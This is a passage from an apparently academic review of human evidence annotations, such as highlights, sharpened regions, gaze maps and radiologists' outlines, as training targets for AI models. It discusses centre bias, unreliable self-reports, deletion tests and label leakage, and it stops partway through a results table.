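The saliency model drops from first place to last, and Das and colleagues conclude that attention from question-answering models matches people better once the centre is discounted. But this test puts the saliency model at a disadvantage, because the remaining human maps all have their weight away from the centre and any model that favours the centre has to do badly on them. The standard errors are also two to three times as large as before, which suggests that perhaps only a tenth to a fifth of the maps were left. The question-answering models lost more than half of their correlation too, so some of their original match with people came from a shared focus on the centre.

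The table omits the figure that matters most for training targets, which is how much people agreed when the evidence was near the edge of the picture. If that agreement were still about 0.6, their maps would clearly reflect the question. If it fell as steeply as the models' did, a network trained on these maps might learn little more than to highlight the middle of the picture.

### How the interface changes the marks

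Before collecting the full dataset, Das and colleagues tried three interfaces. In the first, workers saw a blurred picture and a question, sharpened what they needed and typed an answer. In the second, they also saw the correct answer, and had to sharpen as little as possible while still letting someone else answer from the result. The third was the same as the second but also showed the original sharp picture.

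To compare the interfaces, Das and colleagues showed the partly sharpened pictures to a second group of people and asked them the questions.

| What the second group saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Picture sharpened by workers without the answer | 75.2% |
| Picture sharpened by workers with the answer | 78.7% |
| Picture sharpened by workers with the answer and the original | 71.2% |
| Whole original picture | 80.0% |

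Workers who weren't given the answer often stopped too early. A worker asked how many players were visible might sharpen an area with two players, answer "2" and never find the third. Workers who knew the answer was 3 kept searching until they found all the players, so Das and colleagues chose the second interface, which showed the answer, for VQA-HAT.

The third interface gave workers the most information and produced the least useful marks. Das and colleagues think the task was counterintuitive, because workers had to look at a sharp picture and imagine what someone without it would need. This is a concern for evidence marks in general, since most annotators work in a similar position. The e-SNLI annotators, for example, could see both the label and the full text when they highlighted words. The problem may be smaller for text, because highlighting a sentence is a more familiar task than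 sharpening a picture for an imagined viewer.

The second group's 78.7% accuracy is close to the 80.0% for whole pictures, which is good evidence that the marks are sufficient: a person who sees the sharpened regions and a blurred version of the rest can usually answer the question. It is weaker evidence that the sharpened regions made the answer possible, because people can answer some questions from a blurred picture and guess others from the question alone. Das and colleagues report no accuracy for fully blurred pictures, so it is unclear how many of the 78.7 points the marks account for.

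The experiment also can't show that the marked regions are necessary. Das and colleagues point out that if the cat is enough to answer "What animal is present in the picture?", so is any larger region that includes the cat. They also consider defining necessary evidence pixel by pixel an ill-posed problem, because people would probably still answer correctly if random pixels were blacked out. As with rationales, two sufficient maps can disagree because each leaves out good evidence that the other includes. This interface makes such disagreement likely, since workers had to sharpen as little as possible and earned more by finishing quickly.

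### Tracking the eyes

Eye tracking doesn't require people to imagine what somebody else needs. *VQA-MHUG* (Sood, Kögel and colleagues, 2021) recorded the gaze of 49 people aged 19 to 35 as they read questions and looked at pictures. The dataset has 3,990 pairs of questions and pictures, each viewed by three people for as long as they liked. The mean rank correlation between viewers was 0.769. Their gaze had a correlation of 0.473 with an artificial central map, so by the same rough calculation as before, a shared pull toward the centre would produce a correlation between viewers of only about 0.22.

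The difference between 0.769 for gaze and 0.623 for sharpening doesn't establish that gaze is the more reliable record of evidence. Sood and colleagues replaced each fixation (a moment when the eye rests on one spot) with a smooth, bell-shaped patch, so even cells far from any fixation get slightly different weights depending on their distance from where the person looked. Gaze maps therefore have few ties, whereas the untouched parts of a sharpened map have many. Sood and colleagues also chose questions that are hard for models but that people answer easily and with high agreement. People who agree on the answer probably also agree more than usual about where to find it.

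A test with new viewers suggests that the gaze maps cover nearly everything people need to answer the questions. Sood and colleagues used the maps to mask 300 pictures, leaving visible mainly what people had looked at. Two new participants answered the questions using the masked pictures with 62.43% accuracy, compared with 63.87% for the participants who had seen the full pictures. Two people are too few for a precise comparison, and this test, like the one for VQA-HAT, did not measure accuracy with the question alone.

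Gaze maps from different laboratories also agree fairly well. For *AiR*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2020) recorded the gaze of 20 people with an eye tracker in a virtual-reality headset. Participants read a question, saw the picture for three seconds and then answered. Sood and colleagues showed 195 of these pictures, with their questions, to their own participants on a desktop screen without a time limit. The gaze maps from the two laboratories had a correlation of 0.710, not far below the 0.769 between viewers within one laboratory.

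Sood and colleagues made the same comparison with VQA-HAT and with SALICON, for which people explored blurred pictures freely with a mouse and had no question to answer.

| Dataset | How people made the maps | Correlation with VQA-MHUG gaze | Correlation with a central map |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-MHUG | Gaze, with a question | 0.769 (between viewers) | 0.473 |
| AiR | Gaze, with a question | 0.710 | 0.523 |
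| SALICON | Mouse, without a question | 0.634 | 0.479 |
| VQA-HAT | Mouse, with a question | 0.612 | 0.339 |

(The 0.339 for VQA-HAT is lower than the 0.458 that Das and colleagues found, probably because each group used its own central map and a different selection of questions.)

SALICON's maps match the gaze of people answering questions slightly better than VQA-HAT's do, although the people who made SALICON's maps had no question to answer. The order of the two means little, because ties lower VQA-HAT's score and the comparisons use different sets of pictures. But maps made without a question still score surprisingly close to VQA-HAT's, so much of what rank correlation measures must be agreement about which parts of a picture are interesting in general, such as people and large objects, rather than which parts are evidence for a particular answer.

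The same caution applies to later comparisons between models and people. Sood and colleagues tested five question-answering models from 2017 to 2020 and found that their attention correlated with human gaze at 0.51 to 0.60. The increase from 0.264 in 2016 does not necessarily show progress, because the human maps are different and a central map alone reaches 0.473 on the ones Sood and colleagues used. The most accurate of the five models, which answered 70.24% of questions correctly, had the lowest correlation with human gaze, at 0.509.

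### Gaze and correct answers

Two viewers can agree closely and still both miss the evidence. Chen and colleagues could study this because they recorded each participant's answer as well as their gaze. They selected 1,422 questions on 987 pictures, excluding ambiguous ones. The questions were hard because the relevant objects covered at most 4% of the picture. Participants answered 77.6% correctly on average. All participants were right on 479 questions, while on 934 some were right and others wrong.

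Every question came with a description of its reasoning steps and boxes around the objects needed at each step. To answer a question about the bag to the left of a girl in jeans, for instance, a person has to find the jeans, then the girl and then the bag. Chen and colleagues rescaled each gaze map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged the values inside the relevant box. A score of 0 means the object received as much attention as an average spot in the picture, and a score of 2 means it received two standard deviations more.

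| Reasoning step | Gaze, correct answers | Gaze, incorrect answers |
|---|---|---|
| Read off an attribute of an object | 4.17 | 2.03 |
| Check whether an object has an attribute | 3.58 | 2.51 |
| Follow a relation between objects | 3.58 | 2.38 |
| Find objects of a given kind | 2.95 | 1.98 |
| Compare several objects | 2.72 | 1.86 |

The scores were also higher for correct answers on the other three kinds of step. Centre bias doesn't explain the difference, because the average gaze map for correct answers was almost identical to the one for incorrect answers (a correlation of 0.997). The number of places people looked at doesn't explain it either, because both groups made about ten fixations per picture. Their gaze paths differed most in the last of the three seconds, when people who went on to answer correctly looked towards the objects needed for the final steps and the others looked away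 from the relevant objects.

Some of this gap may come from the questions rather than the viewers. Everybody answered 479 of the questions correctly. These are presumably the easier ones, and they count only toward the scores for correct answers. Across questions, the correlation between accurate gaze and correct answers was modest. It was strongest for comparisons (0.329) and close to zero for steps that narrow down objects by an attribute (0.051). Even people who answered wrongly looked at the relevant objects far more than at the rest of the picture. They may have looked at the right object and misjudged it, which a gaze map can't show.

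When gaze is used as a training target, it therefore makes sense to record people's answers too and leave out the gaze of those who were wrong. This changes little on questions that people find as easy as these. When the task was to read off an attribute, the map that combined everyone's gaze scored 3.95, close to the 4.17 for the map that used only people who answered correctly. Leaving out the others would matter more on tasks where many people fail.

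Wang, Qi and Chen (2025), in *GazeVLM*, used a person's gaze to guide a model while it answers a question, so the gaze can help even if nobody else would look in the same place. They used wearable eye-tracking glasses to collect gaze for 718 questions about 268 high-resolution photographs, taken in places such as libraries, museums and supermarkets. One question asks for the name of the album to the right of a Bruno Mars album. Gaze used as a training target has to meet a stricter standard, because the model will later answer without the person who provided it.

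### Radiologists' outlines

Experts might agree more than crowd workers do, because they know what they are looking for. One test of this used chest X-rays from CheXpert, a large public collection. Two radiologists drew reference outlines for ten kinds of finding on the test images, and three other radiologists then outlined the same findings. All of them knew from the labels which findings each X-ray contained, so they could disagree only about where a finding was and how far it extended.

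Their agreement was best for cardiomegaly, an enlarged heart, with an average intersection over union of about 0.7, compared with about 0.12 for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The heart has a visible border on an X-ray, while the edge of a collapsed region often has to be inferred. Overlap also tended to be lower for small findings, partly because a small difference in where people draw the line lowers the measure more when the area is small. If one radiologist draws a circle with a radius of 10 millimetres around a spot and another draws one of 14 millimetres around the same centre, their intersection over union is 0.51, although they agree about the location.

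For that reason, the second group also marked the single most representative point of each finding. For four of the ten findings, including cardiomegaly and pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), the point fell inside the reference outline more than 90% of the time. Cardiomegaly was easier because radiologists had been instructed to mark the centre of the heart. For consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, only about half of the points fell inside. That figure has a wide margin of error, but it suggests that radiologists sometimes disagree about the location of a finding as well as its edges.

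A model can come closer to the reference outlines than other radiologists do. *CheXseg* (2021) describes a model trained on both expert outlines and maps generated by a neural network. Its overlap with the reference, measured as intersection over union, was higher than the radiologists' by 156% for atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue), 70% for airspace opacity (a hazy area in the lung) and 30% for pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). It did worse than the radiologists on the other findings. Intersection over union can't exceed 1, so a lead of 156% means the radiologists' overlap for atelectasis was at most 0.39. A model trained on expert outlines can learn conventions about where to draw an uncertain edge, and a radiologist from elsewhere may follow different ones, so the model's lead doesn't show that it locates atelectasis better than a radiologist.

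Radiologists' gaze is an even clearer example of agreement that reveals little about which parts of an image are evidence. *Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) reports a correlation of 0.632 between each radiologist's gaze on 91 chest X-rays and the average gaze of the others, similar to the figure for VQA-HAT. After an adjustment for centre bias, the correlation fell to 0.028 (confidence interval 0.002 to 0.055). The radiologists' gaze therefore matched their colleagues' gaze on the same X-ray only slightly better than it matched the general pattern. A likely reason is that chest X-rays all show the same organs in nearly the same positions, and a careful reader checks most of them whether or not anything is wrong. A model trained to reproduce such maps could do well by learning where radiologists usually look, without learning where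 the disease is.

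## What do people's marks miss or misreport?

Annotators can agree closely and still mark the wrong things. People often misreport what influenced their decisions, and psychologists have found this in both shoppers and doctors. For training, omissions are a bigger problem than misreporting, because a mark can point to good evidence even if the annotator never used it. Annotators often miss a second piece of evidence after marking the first, and they can't highlight something that isn't in the text.

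### Reports about one's own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. In their experiments, they changed one detail of a situation, measured whether the change affected people's responses, and then asked people whether it had. In one experiment, 52 passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best. They chose the far-right pair almost four times as often as the far-left pair. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everybody denied its influence when asked about it directly.

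In another experiment, closer to highlighting, Nisbett and Wilson gave 152 students a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some students read the full scene, and others read a version missing the description of the baby's messy crib, the description of the baby, or both. Leaving out a description changed the average rating of the scene's emotional impact by less than 0.1 on a seven-point scale. Yet 86% of the students who read the crib description said it increased the impact.

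This amounts to a deletion test of a human rationale, with people instead of a model as the readers, and the rationale failed. But the drowning remained in every version, and it may have been so harrowing that smaller details could not affect the ratings. Nisbett and Wilson also concede that students may have given the answer they thought the experimenter wanted.

They attribute these errors to people judging how plausible it is that something would have influenced them, rather than consulting a memory of their own thinking. The best evidence for this comes from comparing people's reports with outsiders' guesses. In one experiment, students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", which made them more likely to answer "Tide" when they later had to name a detergent. On average, the pairs raised the frequency of the intended answers from 10% to 20%, but students almost never mentioned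 them as a reason. Other people, who only read a description of the experiment, estimated which pairs would have an effect. Their estimates correlated with the students' own reports, and both correlated slightly negatively with the real effects. If the students had privileged knowledge of their own thinking, their reports should have been more accurate than the outsiders' estimates.

On this theory, people report correctly when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. Someone who highlights a slur in a hateful post is therefore probably right about what influenced them. They are more likely to miss influences that don't look like evidence, just as the shoppers missed the effect of position.

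These experiments can't show how often people are wrong in general. Nisbett and Wilson looked for situations in which people would misjudge what influenced them, although their own predictions were no more accurate than the participants' reports. They also acknowledge that participants may often have been right that something else mattered more than the detail under study. Critics replied that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report on, and that some of the related experiments used inappropriate statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those experiments found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. Almost thirty years later, in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) called Nisbett and Wilson's article perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but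 knew of no experimental programme that continued its work.

### What doctors say they use

Judgment analysis measures more systematically how well experts know what affects their judgments. An expert judges many cases that vary in the same set of cues, and a regression estimates how much each cue affected the judgments. Researchers also ask the expert how much each cue mattered and compare the answers with the regression weights.

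Evans, Harries and colleagues studied doctors around Plymouth in 1993 for *General practitioners' tacit and stated policies*. Each doctor saw 130 imaginary patients on a computer and rated how likely they would be to prescribe a cholesterol-lowering drug. The screen listed 13 cues for each patient, including cholesterol level, age, smoking and family history of heart disease. Evans and colleagues generated the cue values at random and kept the correlation between any two cues below 0.20, which makes their effects easier to separate. Afterwards, the doctors rated how much each cue had influenced their decisions, from 0 to 10, and said whether it had made them more or less likely to prescribe.

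| Cue | Doctors who said it made them more likely to prescribe (of 34) | Doctors whose decisions showed this effect (of 33) | Median stated weight | Mean regression weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Higher cholesterol | 34 | 31 | 9.0 | 0.38 |
| Diabetes | 28 | 20 | 7.0 | 0.15 |
| Patient wants treatment | 27 | 16 | 6.0 | 0.17 |
| Family history of heart disease | 31 | 7 | 7.0 | 0.06 |
| High blood pressure | 27 | 7 | 6.0 | 0.06 |
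| Evidence of arteriosclerosis | 28 | 6 | 6.0 | 0.09 |

The counts of doctors probably exaggerate the gap between what doctors said they used and what they used in their decisions. With 130 cases and 13 cues, a regression weight below about 0.15 is not statistically significant, so a doctor who used family history a little would count as not using it. The weights themselves avoid this problem and still show a large gap. The median doctor rated family history 7 and cholesterol 9, but the average regression weight for cholesterol was about six times the weight for family history.

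Doctors were usually right when they said that they had ignored a cue, but their reports of having used one were unreliable. Evans and colleagues conclude that doctors generally believed they used many more cues than they did.

Specialists judging their own field did no better. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues (1986), in *Inability of rheumatologists to describe their true policies for assessing rheumatoid arthritis*, asked 89 British and Australian rheumatologists how important various clinical and laboratory measures were to them. These stated policies explained only 39% of the variance in the rheumatologists' own judgments of patients described on paper. Yet such judgments seem consistent enough to describe. Kirwan, Chaput de Saintonge and colleagues had earlier studied two rheumatologists in *Clinical judgment in rheumatoid arthritis* (1983). Models using three clinical variables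 reproduced over 94% of the variance in each doctor's judgments, but they differed markedly from each other and from what the doctors believed they were doing.

### Inferring the evidence from performance

*Bubbles* (Gosselin and Schyns, 2001) introduced a similar method for pictures. A viewer sees a picture, such as a face, only through a few small windows at random positions, and has to categorise it, for instance as a man or a woman. The windows move on every trial. After many trials, the experimenter calculates how often the viewer was right when each spot was visible.

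Suppose a viewer is right on 75% of all trials. If accuracy is 90% on the trials that reveal the left eye and 75% on those that reveal the chin, seeing the eye helped and seeing the chin didn't. The viewer never has to say or mark what they used. The method can also show whether people use different parts of a face to judge identity, gender and expression, because the pictures can stay the same while the question changes.

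Eye movements correlate strongly with the regions that Bubbles identifies, but people also look at some features automatically, whether or not those features help with the task. A feature that attracts the eye without improving the answer would appear in a gaze map but not in a Bubbles map.

The method can also distort the results, because a viewer who can't see the eyes has to rely on the mouth, so the map may include features that the viewer would ignore in the full picture. It also needs many trials on comparable pictures, with the relevant parts in about the same place, and it averages the results. That suits faces much better than the varied photographs in a training set, so the method is more useful for checking a sample of people's marks than for replacing them.

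### Gaze and highlights on the same sentences

Gaze and highlights differ for text as well. *Rather a Nurse than a Physician* (Eberle, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2023) compared them on sentences from SST-2, the film-review collection. The highlights came from annotators recruited by Jakobsen and colleagues. The gaze came from ZuCo, a separate dataset of eye movements recorded by camera as native English speakers read the sentences. For each sentence, Eberle and colleagues compared the words that a majority of annotators had highlighted with the same number of words that had received the most gaze.

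Cohen's kappa between readers' gaze and the highlights was 0.31. If the highlights cover 30% of the words, about 52% of the highlighted words were also among the most viewed, compared with 30% by chance. The highlights agreed more with RoBERTa, a language model, than with gaze. Kappa was 0.46 between the highlights and the words that layer-wise relevance propagation identified as mattering most to RoBERTa, and 0.26 between gaze and those same words.

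Different people supplied the gaze and the highlights, so the 0.31 doesn't show that the annotators misreported their reasons. Some of the disagreement must come from differences between individuals, since even people who all highlight don't fully agree. People also look longer at long or unfamiliar words, regardless of how much those words contribute to the sentiment, and they have to look at many words just to follow the sentence. A better test would record a person's gaze while they classify a sentence and then have the same person highlight it.

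Eberle and colleagues describe highlights as a record of how people justify an outcome after the fact, not of how they reached it. That seems right, and it means a dataset of rationales can't serve as a record of human reasoning, though it doesn't settle whether the dataset can serve as a training target.

### Why poor self-reports can be good targets

To train a model that answers correctly, people only have to mark evidence that bears on the label. This can be easier than accurately reporting what they relied on, as the Plymouth doctors show. Most of them said they had considered family history, blood pressure and arteriosclerosis, all real risk factors for heart disease, but their decisions depended much more on cholesterol, diabetes and whether the patient wanted the drug. Evans and colleagues think the doctors knew the first three factors mattered but couldn't weigh so many at once.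 A model meant to predict heart disease would therefore do better to learn from the factors the doctors said they considered than from their decisions, which neglected some of those factors.

A model meant to predict the doctors' prescriptions would need the regression weights instead. So how much self-knowledge matters depends on where the labels come from. If a label records something outside the annotator, such as whether a patient later had a heart attack, influences the annotator didn't notice are just errors. But in most text datasets with rationales, the label is itself a human judgment.

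Suppose annotators tend to rate long film reviews more harshly without noticing. Length then affects their labels, but they never mark it as evidence. A model trained to ignore unmarked features would predict new labels from the same annotators slightly less well than one that had learned to use length, even though it would arguably classify sentiment better. Lower in-distribution accuracy after explanation supervision therefore doesn't always mean the marks were bad.

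An evidence mark also shows only that a cue matters, not whether it counts for or against a decision, so a model still has to learn the direction from the labels. Smoking raises the risk of heart disease, but 19 of the doctors said they were less likely to prescribe a cholesterol drug to smokers, and 11 said they were more likely to. Some of the 19 thought treating cholesterol was a waste of money while the patient continued to smoke, and others wanted to withhold the drug until the patient stopped. If all 30 had highlighted "heavy smoker" in a patient's notes, their marks would have agreed perfectly, even though smoking influenced their decisions in opposite directions.

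### Testing rationales by deletion

In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied ERASER's deletion tests to human marks to see what the marks leave out. They trained several models on each of six text collections, including e-SNLI, FEVER, MultiRC and Movie Reviews.

Comprehensiveness is again the drop in probability after removing the marked words. Carton and colleagues reverse the scale for sufficiency, defining it as one minus the drop when only the marked words remain, so a good rationale scores close to 1 on both measures. With RoBERTa, their most accurate model, average comprehensiveness was only between 0.3 and 0.5. So in many cases the model could still reach much the same answer without any of the words people had marked.

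For example, an annotator marked only one of the two personal attacks in a Wikipedia comment. Removing the marked attack lowered the model's probability by just 0.001, because the other attack was enough to support the prediction. Annotators for this collection were told to mark every personal attack, so the omission was the annotator's mistake. The original annotators of Movie Reviews, by contrast, were not told to find all the evidence, and they marked about 11% of the words.

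A rationale can also leave out text needed to understand the marked words. One FEVER claim is that *No Way Out* was released in 1997. The evidence text introduces *No Way Out* as Puff Daddy's debut album in one sentence and gives the release date in the next. The annotator didn't mark the album's title, and sufficiency was 0.005. People who have just read the first sentence know what "it" refers to in the second, so they can easily forget that someone reading only the marked words wouldn't.

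A deletion score depends on the model as well as the marks, so a low score doesn't always mean that the marks are wrong. In one e-SNLI pair, one sentence says that a man "sits" on a couch and the other that he is "laying" down. Annotators marked those two words, which contain the contradiction, but sufficiency was only 0.002. Carton and colleagues attribute this to the model, which had not learned that a person can't do both at once. In five of the six collections, human rationales had lower sufficiency with RoBERTa than with logistic regression or a random forest, which are simpler and less accurate. This may be because a model trained on whole sentences handles disconnected words poorly.

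An incomplete rationale can still contain most of the information a model needs to make a prediction. Movie Reviews, for example, had the second-highest comprehensiveness with RoBERTa, even though nobody had asked its annotators to be thorough.

### Redundant and dependent evidence

Carton and colleagues also removed random words from each rationale, a few at a time, to see how the words work together. Each removed word returns to the unmarked text, so if it is good evidence by itself, the model can use it there and comprehensiveness falls quickly. If sufficiency stays about the same, the remaining marked words must have carried the same information. They found both results in all three collections in which a model classifies a single text: Movie Reviews, the film-review sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the Wikipedia comments.

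In e-SNLI and MultiRC, where a model has to relate two texts, the pattern was mostly reversed. Sufficiency fell quickly and comprehensiveness slowly, which suggests that the marked words depend on each other. For example, "holds a stick" is a contradiction only when paired with "empty-handed". An annotator who marks only part of such evidence hasn't justified the answer.

Missing evidence is therefore likely to be a greater problem for sentiment and abuse than for inference. Telling people to mark all the evidence matters most for training data in those two tasks, though the marks on the Wikipedia comments were incomplete even with that instruction.

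### Evidence through absence

Some labels depend on what a text lacks. For example, a Wikipedia comment is harmless if it contains no attack, and no particular words show this. Annotators marked about 35% of the words in comments that contained a personal attack and less than 5% in those that didn't. In e-SNLI, they marked close to 40% of the words in entailments but only 16% in neutral pairs. Jakobsen and colleagues excluded neutral sentences from DynaSent because they assumed that neutral sentiment comes from a lack of evidence.

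An empty rationale can look excellent in a deletion test. RoBERTa had a strong habit of predicting "no attack", even for an empty input. When a commenter wrote "makes sense . have a good one ." and the annotator marked nothing, sufficiency was 0.971, because the model gave almost the same answer to no text at all. Carton and colleagues therefore rescale the score so that an empty rationale gets 0 and a perfect one gets 1:

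normalised sufficiency = (sufficiency − sufficiency of an empty text) / (1 − sufficiency of an empty text)

If an empty text has a sufficiency of 0.96 and the marked words have 0.97, the normalised score is (0.97 − 0.96) / (1 − 0.96), or 0.25. After this normalisation, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than an empty text.

Rationales with no marks are hard to train on. Augmentation that hides all unmarked text would give the model a blank input with the label "harmless". An attribution loss like the one Ross and colleagues used would penalize the model for relying on any word in the text, which gives it no information about where the evidence is. This penalty could even do harm, because a classifier has to respond to every word that might be an attack in order to determine that none of them is. For classes like "harmless", training on the labels alone may be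 better.

### Diffuse evidence

Evidence can also be spread so widely that no mark captures it, as with a colour cast over a whole photograph or the texture of a surface. A person can outline an animal with distinctive fur, but the outline also contains the animal's shape. The mark records only a location, so it gives the model no information about whether the person meant the fur or the shape.

Bubbles also misses cues that are visible through every window, because the viewer does equally well wherever the windows are and the resulting map is flat. Methods that locate evidence by hiding parts of a picture can't detect evidence that is spread across the whole picture.

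The problem also occurs in text, but is milder. Eberle and colleagues had three people highlight each of 100 short biographies of dentists, surgeons, nurses, psychologists and physicians. Annotators agreed most on dentists and least on physicians. Biographies of dentists and surgeons nearly always contain an obvious word such as "dental" or "surgery", which annotators reliably highlighted. The words "medical" and "medicine" appeared in only half of the physicians' biographies, and annotators highlighted them in 60 to 70% of those. Readers may recognise a physician from a general impression of medical work and the lack of a named speciality, which are difficult to highlight. The best model also did worse on physicians, with an F1 of 0.80 compared with 0.98 for dentists, so the low agreement is probably due more to the texts than to careless annotation.

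### Marking after seeing the answer

Annotators often know the label before they mark the evidence. This can make their marks more complete, as it did for Das and colleagues' workers, but it also encourages them to mark anything that fits the label, including things that would fit other labels equally well.

For example, Eberle and colleagues asked some annotators why a biography described, say, a surgeon, and others why it described a surgeon rather than a physician. Annotators marked an average of eight words for the first question and four for the second. In one surgeon's biography, they marked "medical degree" only for the first question. Physicians also have medical degrees, so the phrase does little to help a model choose between the two occupations.

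The comparison is imperfect because annotators for the contrastive question also went through a selection round with clear guidelines, which could have led them to mark less. Eberle and colleagues emphasise how similar the choices were. People who answered different versions of the question agreed about as much as people who answered the same version. The annotators seem to have chosen the same central words and disagreed mainly about how much supporting material to add.

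Tests of people's marks can also mislead when the annotators knew the label. In four of Carton and colleagues' six collections, RoBERTa was more accurate when given only the marked words than when given the full text, in some cases after training on marked words as well. This would be strong evidence that people pick out what matters and leave out distractions, except that marks can also reveal the label in other ways. In e-SNLI, annotators knew the label and marked far more words for entailments than for neutral pairs, partly because of the interface's rules for neutral pairs. A model trained on marked words alone could learn to infer the label from the number and position of the words instead of their meaning.

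How much this helped is unclear. Training on marked words significantly raised accuracy on e-SNLI, which is consistent with such a leak. But rationales did not improve accuracy on the Wikipedia comments, where the clue was even plainer because harmless comments usually had no marks. Only 1,049 of the Wikipedia comments had rationales, however, so the model had little to learn from. Researchers could test for a leak by keeping the number and position of the marks but replacing the marked words with meaningless ones. Any accuracy above chance would then come from the pattern of marking.

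### Influence from a model's suggestions

Annotators may soon see drafted evidence as well as the label, because it is cheaper to have a language model write the draft and ask people to check it, as Mihaila did. An experiment on a related task suggests that such drafts could sway them. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues, 2025) used 100 common-sense questions from Social IQA and CommonsenseQA, each with one correct and one incorrect answer. The language model GPT-4o wrote one argument that each answer was plausible and one that it was not. People then rated the answers from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely) after reading one argument or both. Five people rated each answer in each condition, giving 3,000 new ratings. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study.

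| Mean plausibility rating | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social IQA, correct answer | 4.11 | 3.84 | 2.72 | 3.36 |
| Social IQA, incorrect answer | 2.34 | 2.81 | 1.85 | 2.39 |
| CommonsenseQA, correct answer | 4.35 | 3.91 | 3.28 | 3.70 |
| CommonsenseQA, incorrect answer | 2.41 | 2.86 | 1.96 | 2.24 |

Arguments against the correct answer had the largest effect, lowering its rating by more than a point. Arguments in favour raised the ratings of incorrect answers by almost half a point but lowered the ratings of correct ones. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people doubt it, because people don't normally argue for obvious things. The people in the earlier study may also have used the scale differently. Comparing only the new ratings avoids this uncertainty. These were 0.6 to 1.1 points higher after an argument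 in favour than after an argument against, depending on the collection and the answer.

The arguments added no facts about the situation. For a question about where a person without a car might listen to the radio in private, GPT-4o wrote one argument that a bedroom is private and another that people often share bedrooms. Everybody knows both things, but which argument people had just read still affected their judgment.

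Palta and colleagues measured judgments of answers, and a highlight is a different kind of suggestion from a written argument, so their result doesn't show that people who check a model's highlights will accept bad ones. But it makes high agreement among these checkers harder to interpret, because seeing the same highlights may shift all their judgments in the same direction. Comparing their marks with those of people who start from an unmarked text would reveal any shift.

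Asking the checkers whether the draft influenced them probably would not reveal whether it did. Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which 60 students guessed how the average student would behave in three studies, after some of them had learned how one particular student had behaved. This information strongly affected guesses about some of the studies and had no effect on guesses about others, but those students reported relying on it to the same moderate degree every time.

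## Does training on highlighted words make text models generalise better?

Training on highlighted words can make text models more accurate, usually by a few percentage points at most. Neural models tend to gain more on kinds of text they were not trained on. However, a test with 15 training runs per method suggests that these gains don't come from models relying more on the highlighted words.

### Early results on film reviews

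Zaidan and colleagues worked with 2,000 film reviews, half positive and half negative. One member of the team highlighted evidence in 1,800 of them, marking an average of 8.55 phrases per review. The classifier was a support vector machine, a simple model that gives every word a weight and labels a review positive if the weights of its words add up to a high total.

To use the highlights, they made copies of each training review with one highlighted phrase deleted. A positive review had to score higher than each of its copies by a set margin:

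w · x − w · v ≥ μ

Here, w is the list of word weights, x is the review, v is the copy and μ is the margin. Because the review and the copy differ only in the deleted phrase, the constraint affects only the weights of words in that phrase. If the phrase is "the romance was enchanting", the weights of the words that disappear with it must add up to at least μ. For a negative review, deleting a phrase must raise the score instead. Training penalises violations of a constraint but still allows them, so one bad highlight doesn't ruin the training.

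With the largest training set, which had at most 1,600 reviews, the highlights raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%. That removed about a third of the errors, but the test set had only 200 reviews, so the gain was about seven more correct answers. The test reviews came from the same collection as the training reviews, so the experiment didn't test whether highlights help with other kinds of text.

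Three of the four people Zaidan and colleagues timed took roughly twice as long to label and highlight a review as to only label it, and the fourth took more than four times as long. A fair comparison would therefore give the labels-only classifier about twice as many reviews, but the collection was too small for that at the largest training size.

Zaidan and Eisner (2008), in *Modeling Annotators*, found significant gains with each of several annotators' highlights, so the effect did not depend on one careful person. Human annotators may not even have been necessary, since Yessenalina, Choi and Cardie (2010), in *Automatically generating annotator rationales to improve sentiment classification*, had a program generate the rationales and found them "just as helpful as human rationales".

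### Reading only the highlighted words

If highlights contain what a model needs, a model that reads only the highlighted words should do at least as well as one that reads everything. Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) tested this in *What to Learn, and How* using BERT, a small language model, and three ERASER collections: MultiRC (reading comprehension), FEVER (fact checking) and e-SNLI (inference). They trained BERT on full texts and then removed all unhighlighted words from the test texts.

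When a model trained on full texts was given only the highlighted words, its accuracy rose from 68.1% to 73.9% on MultiRC, hardly changed on FEVER, and fell from 89.7% to 73.9% on e-SNLI. The fall on e-SNLI was partly due to the model's unfamiliarity with shortened texts. After training on both full and shortened texts, the model was almost perfect on e-SNLI's highlights. Carton, Kanoria and Tan don't take this as evidence that the highlights are good, because the pattern of marking in e-SNLI can reveal the label.

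Even on MultiRC, the highlights made some answers wrong while correcting others. With only the highlighted words, the model was wrong on 26% of the questions, and it answered 27% of those correctly when it had the full text. The highlights therefore turned about 7 right answers in every 100 into wrong ones, and must have corrected about 13 to produce the net gain of 6. In one story, Mandy likes making pictures of flowers, and the question is whether she likes making pictures of baseball. The annotator did not highlight the words about flowers, and the model gave the wrong answer.

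Carton, Kanoria and Tan deliberately introduced errors into the MultiRC highlights to find out which kinds matter most. The highlights lost their advantage over the full text after about 40% of their words were deleted at random. Adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. A model that has to find the evidence for itself should therefore include too much rather than too little.

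Carton, Kanoria and Tan used a pair of BERT networks in which an extractor chooses words and a predictor answers from those words alone. The extractor is trained on human highlights, which are available only during training. The standard loss treats each word as a separate yes-or-no decision, so it penalises leaving out a highlighted word as much as including an unhighlighted one.

| | BERT on full text | Extractor trained without marks | Extractor trained with marks | Best variant |
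|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC, accuracy | 68.1% | 67.2% | 67.0% | 71.2% |
| MultiRC, F1 with human marks | – | 22.2 | 46.5 | 57.1 |
| FEVER, accuracy | 90.2% | 88.3% | 90.7% | 91.5% |
| FEVER, F1 with human marks | – | 22.6 | 68.4 | 81.2 |
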